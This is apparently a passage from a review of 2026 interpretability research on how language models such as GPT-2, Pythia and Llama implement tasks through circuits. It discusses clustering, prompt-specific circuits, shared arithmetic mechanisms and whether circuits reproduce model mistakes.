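1. For each example, compute the attribution score of every edge.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per example and cluster the examples.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster and test it on new examples.

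This procedure avoids a weakness of the greedy search for regions, which selects inputs using the same swaps that determine the score. It groups inputs by attribution, so a circuit's faithfulness on new examples provides a separate check.

When the data contained several tasks, every cluster held examples of only one task. Within a task, the researchers had to set the number of clusters to the number of versions. When they didn't, the method typically made ten clusters for two or three versions.

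As a control, they split the same examples at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. The clustered circuits clearly separated the two versions for four of the seven hardest pairs, and the random groups showed a boundary for two. This difference is small, since if the six boundaries were distributed at random among the fourteen results, at least four would belong to the clustered circuits about 30 percent of the time. The make-up of the clusters is more convincing, because 87 to 100 percent of the examples were in clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50 percent for random assignment.

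A clean split still doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. In Llama, the clustering perfectly separates sums written in symbols from sums written in words, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" The circuits for the two share only about half of their edges, yet they are nearly interchangeable for producing the answer. On sums in words, the symbol circuit scores 1.00 and the word circuit scores 0.97. On sums in symbols, the symbol circuit scores 0.93 and the word circuit scores 0.90.

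For this reason, Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses. They also leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster, which is necessary for making predictions with a set of separate circuits.

### The same head with different inputs

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed method, which finds a circuit for each prompt. The method starts from the components that directly support the answer. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending to the token it does. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction the head reads. The method then does the same for each head that sent one of these signals, working back through the network.

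One study traced circuits for many prompts of the recipient task and grouped them by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed more families, and smaller ones, based on the wording of the sentence.

The two families in GPT-2 use many of the same components, including a head that copies the recipient's name to the output, but this head receives different signals in each family. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is "Kelly", and four earlier heads mark that name as the second item of a pair. When the recipient comes first, that cue would lead to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

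Tests that only keep or remove edges could easily miss this difference. An edge that is kept carries whatever signal the prompt produces, so the same edge can work for both kinds of prompt. In Rai and colleagues' results for GPT-2, the circuit for prompts with the recipient second scores 0.55 on prompts with the recipient first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit for recipient-first prompts.

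Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used shared components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to a language. Circuits for more closely related languages were also more alike, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the families themselves. A language model wrote them from texts in which the signal was strong, and only 63 percent of the descriptions for GPT-2 fitted such texts better than random ones in a statistical test. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The families are groups of similar circuits, and similarity alone doesn't establish how many computations there are.

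### Different circuits for one computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different have to work differently. In their main task, the prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to copy the sixth word. The rule is always the same, but the researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control that mixed all four. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

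The circuits varied a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared roughly 54 percent of their edges, but two from different samples of the same band shared only about 56 percent. Most of the variation was therefore unrelated to word frequency. When several edges can do the same job, small differences in the examples determine which ones the search keeps.

The circuits differed much less in function. In the largest model, they were right 88 percent of the time on their own band and 86 percent on the others. The researchers also started from a core of edges common to all five conditions and measured how much accuracy rose when they added edges from one band's circuit. The gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as the gain on that band, depending on the model. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one band, but the gains equal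 the whole accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test probably added every edge outside the core. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99 percent of that gap.

These averages obscure a difference in the largest model, where circuits for rarer words were right 92 percent of the time on frequent words, but circuits for frequent words were right only 72 percent of the time on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words have more edges, including most of those in the circuits for frequent words.

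They also report an IIA of at least 0.94 for swaps between bands in the four larger models. This is weaker support than it seems, because the swap replaces all the activity at the last token in a late layer, such as layer 23 of 24, where the network may already have found the answer. The trivial model would pass the same test, so the test can't show that the bands reach the answer by the same steps.

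As a control, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of these networks used different groups of components for the two rules. The same extraction method then found circuits that transferred almost perfectly between samples of one rule, while edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. This makes the transfer results more persuasive, because it shows that the method can detect a real difference, at least when it is this large.

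A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers ablate the rest of the network. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges outside the circuit, which can make an incomplete circuit look complete. For the common core in the largest Pythia model, this looser test raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

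Bayat Makou and colleagues limit their conclusion to edges between components. They did not look for differences in features inside a component, where Franco and colleagues found theirs. The two studies also varied different things. The first found one computation across word frequencies and the second found several across sentence structures, so their results do not contradict each other.

### One addition mechanism for months and numbers

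Sometimes a single mechanism handles tasks that people would naturally separate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around its circular representation of the months. It uses the same addition for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

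The researchers first used DAS to find where the model combines the starting month and the number of months. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap either one separately, with an IIA above 95 percent. Just after the block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could now swap the answer.

They then swapped activity between tasks. Moving the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", and these swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, moving the result of "six months after August" into a sum should produce 14. The model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the swaps produced different numbers for them, so the model had kept the sum and not just the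 month.

These swaps also explain some mistakes. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but moving its internal result into an addition problem can reveal the correct total of 30. For the month questions the model answered incorrectly, 63 percent of the swaps revealed the correct total, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

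A piecewise model with one region for months and another for sums would not have predicted the outcome of any of these swaps. Feucht and colleagues could make a prediction because their explanation has the same variable, the sum, in both tasks. The swap results are therefore stronger evidence for a common mechanism than edge overlap or transfer between circuits, although many of the swaps failed.

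Whether this is one mechanism still depends on the level of detail. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP block. These neurons fall into groups that track different properties of the sum, such as its last digit or whether it is odd or even. Like the arithmetic heuristics described earlier, these groups all work on the same input, so dividing the inputs into regions would not separate them.

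### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Most evidence for circuits comes from prompts that the network answers correctly. Franco and colleagues traced only such prompts, and other studies choose tasks on which the network makes few mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits also reproduce the network's mistakes, counting a match only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer.

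For the recipient task in GPT-2 small, they tested a well-known circuit that earlier researchers had assembled by hand and three found by algorithms. With the rest of the network held at its average activity, the circuits gave the network's answer on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts the network got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. The handmade circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 percent of the network's mistakes. The network is wrong on fewer than one prompt in a hundred, so these failures hardly affect the circuit's average score.

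The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. In a test on difficult science questions, a Gemma model had answered 38 percent of the examples used to find the circuit incorrectly. A circuit with 1 percent of the edges still matched 80.3 percent of the model's correct answers but only 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because mistakes tend to be close decisions, which a small disturbance can change. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank in several of the science-question tests but remained for the recipient task. There were also exceptions, such as a circuit for completing code documentation that reproduced 69.4 percent of the mistakes and 65.6 percent of the correct answers.

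They then searched for what the handmade circuit had left out. That circuit contained 26 attention heads, each active at particular tokens, and they added 63 combinations of a head and a token. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the mistakes, up from 14.2 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 41.3 percent of the mistakes at best, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4 percent.

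Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would carry if the object were "snack", the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. Leaving out the object's influence, as the original circuit did, is nearly always harmless when the network is right.

A researcher who saw only the failures might have put these prompts in a separate region and looked for a second circuit. The larger circuit accounts for most of these prompts without dividing the inputs into regions, and its added heads interact with those already there. But it is much less compact and still misses a quarter of the mistakes.
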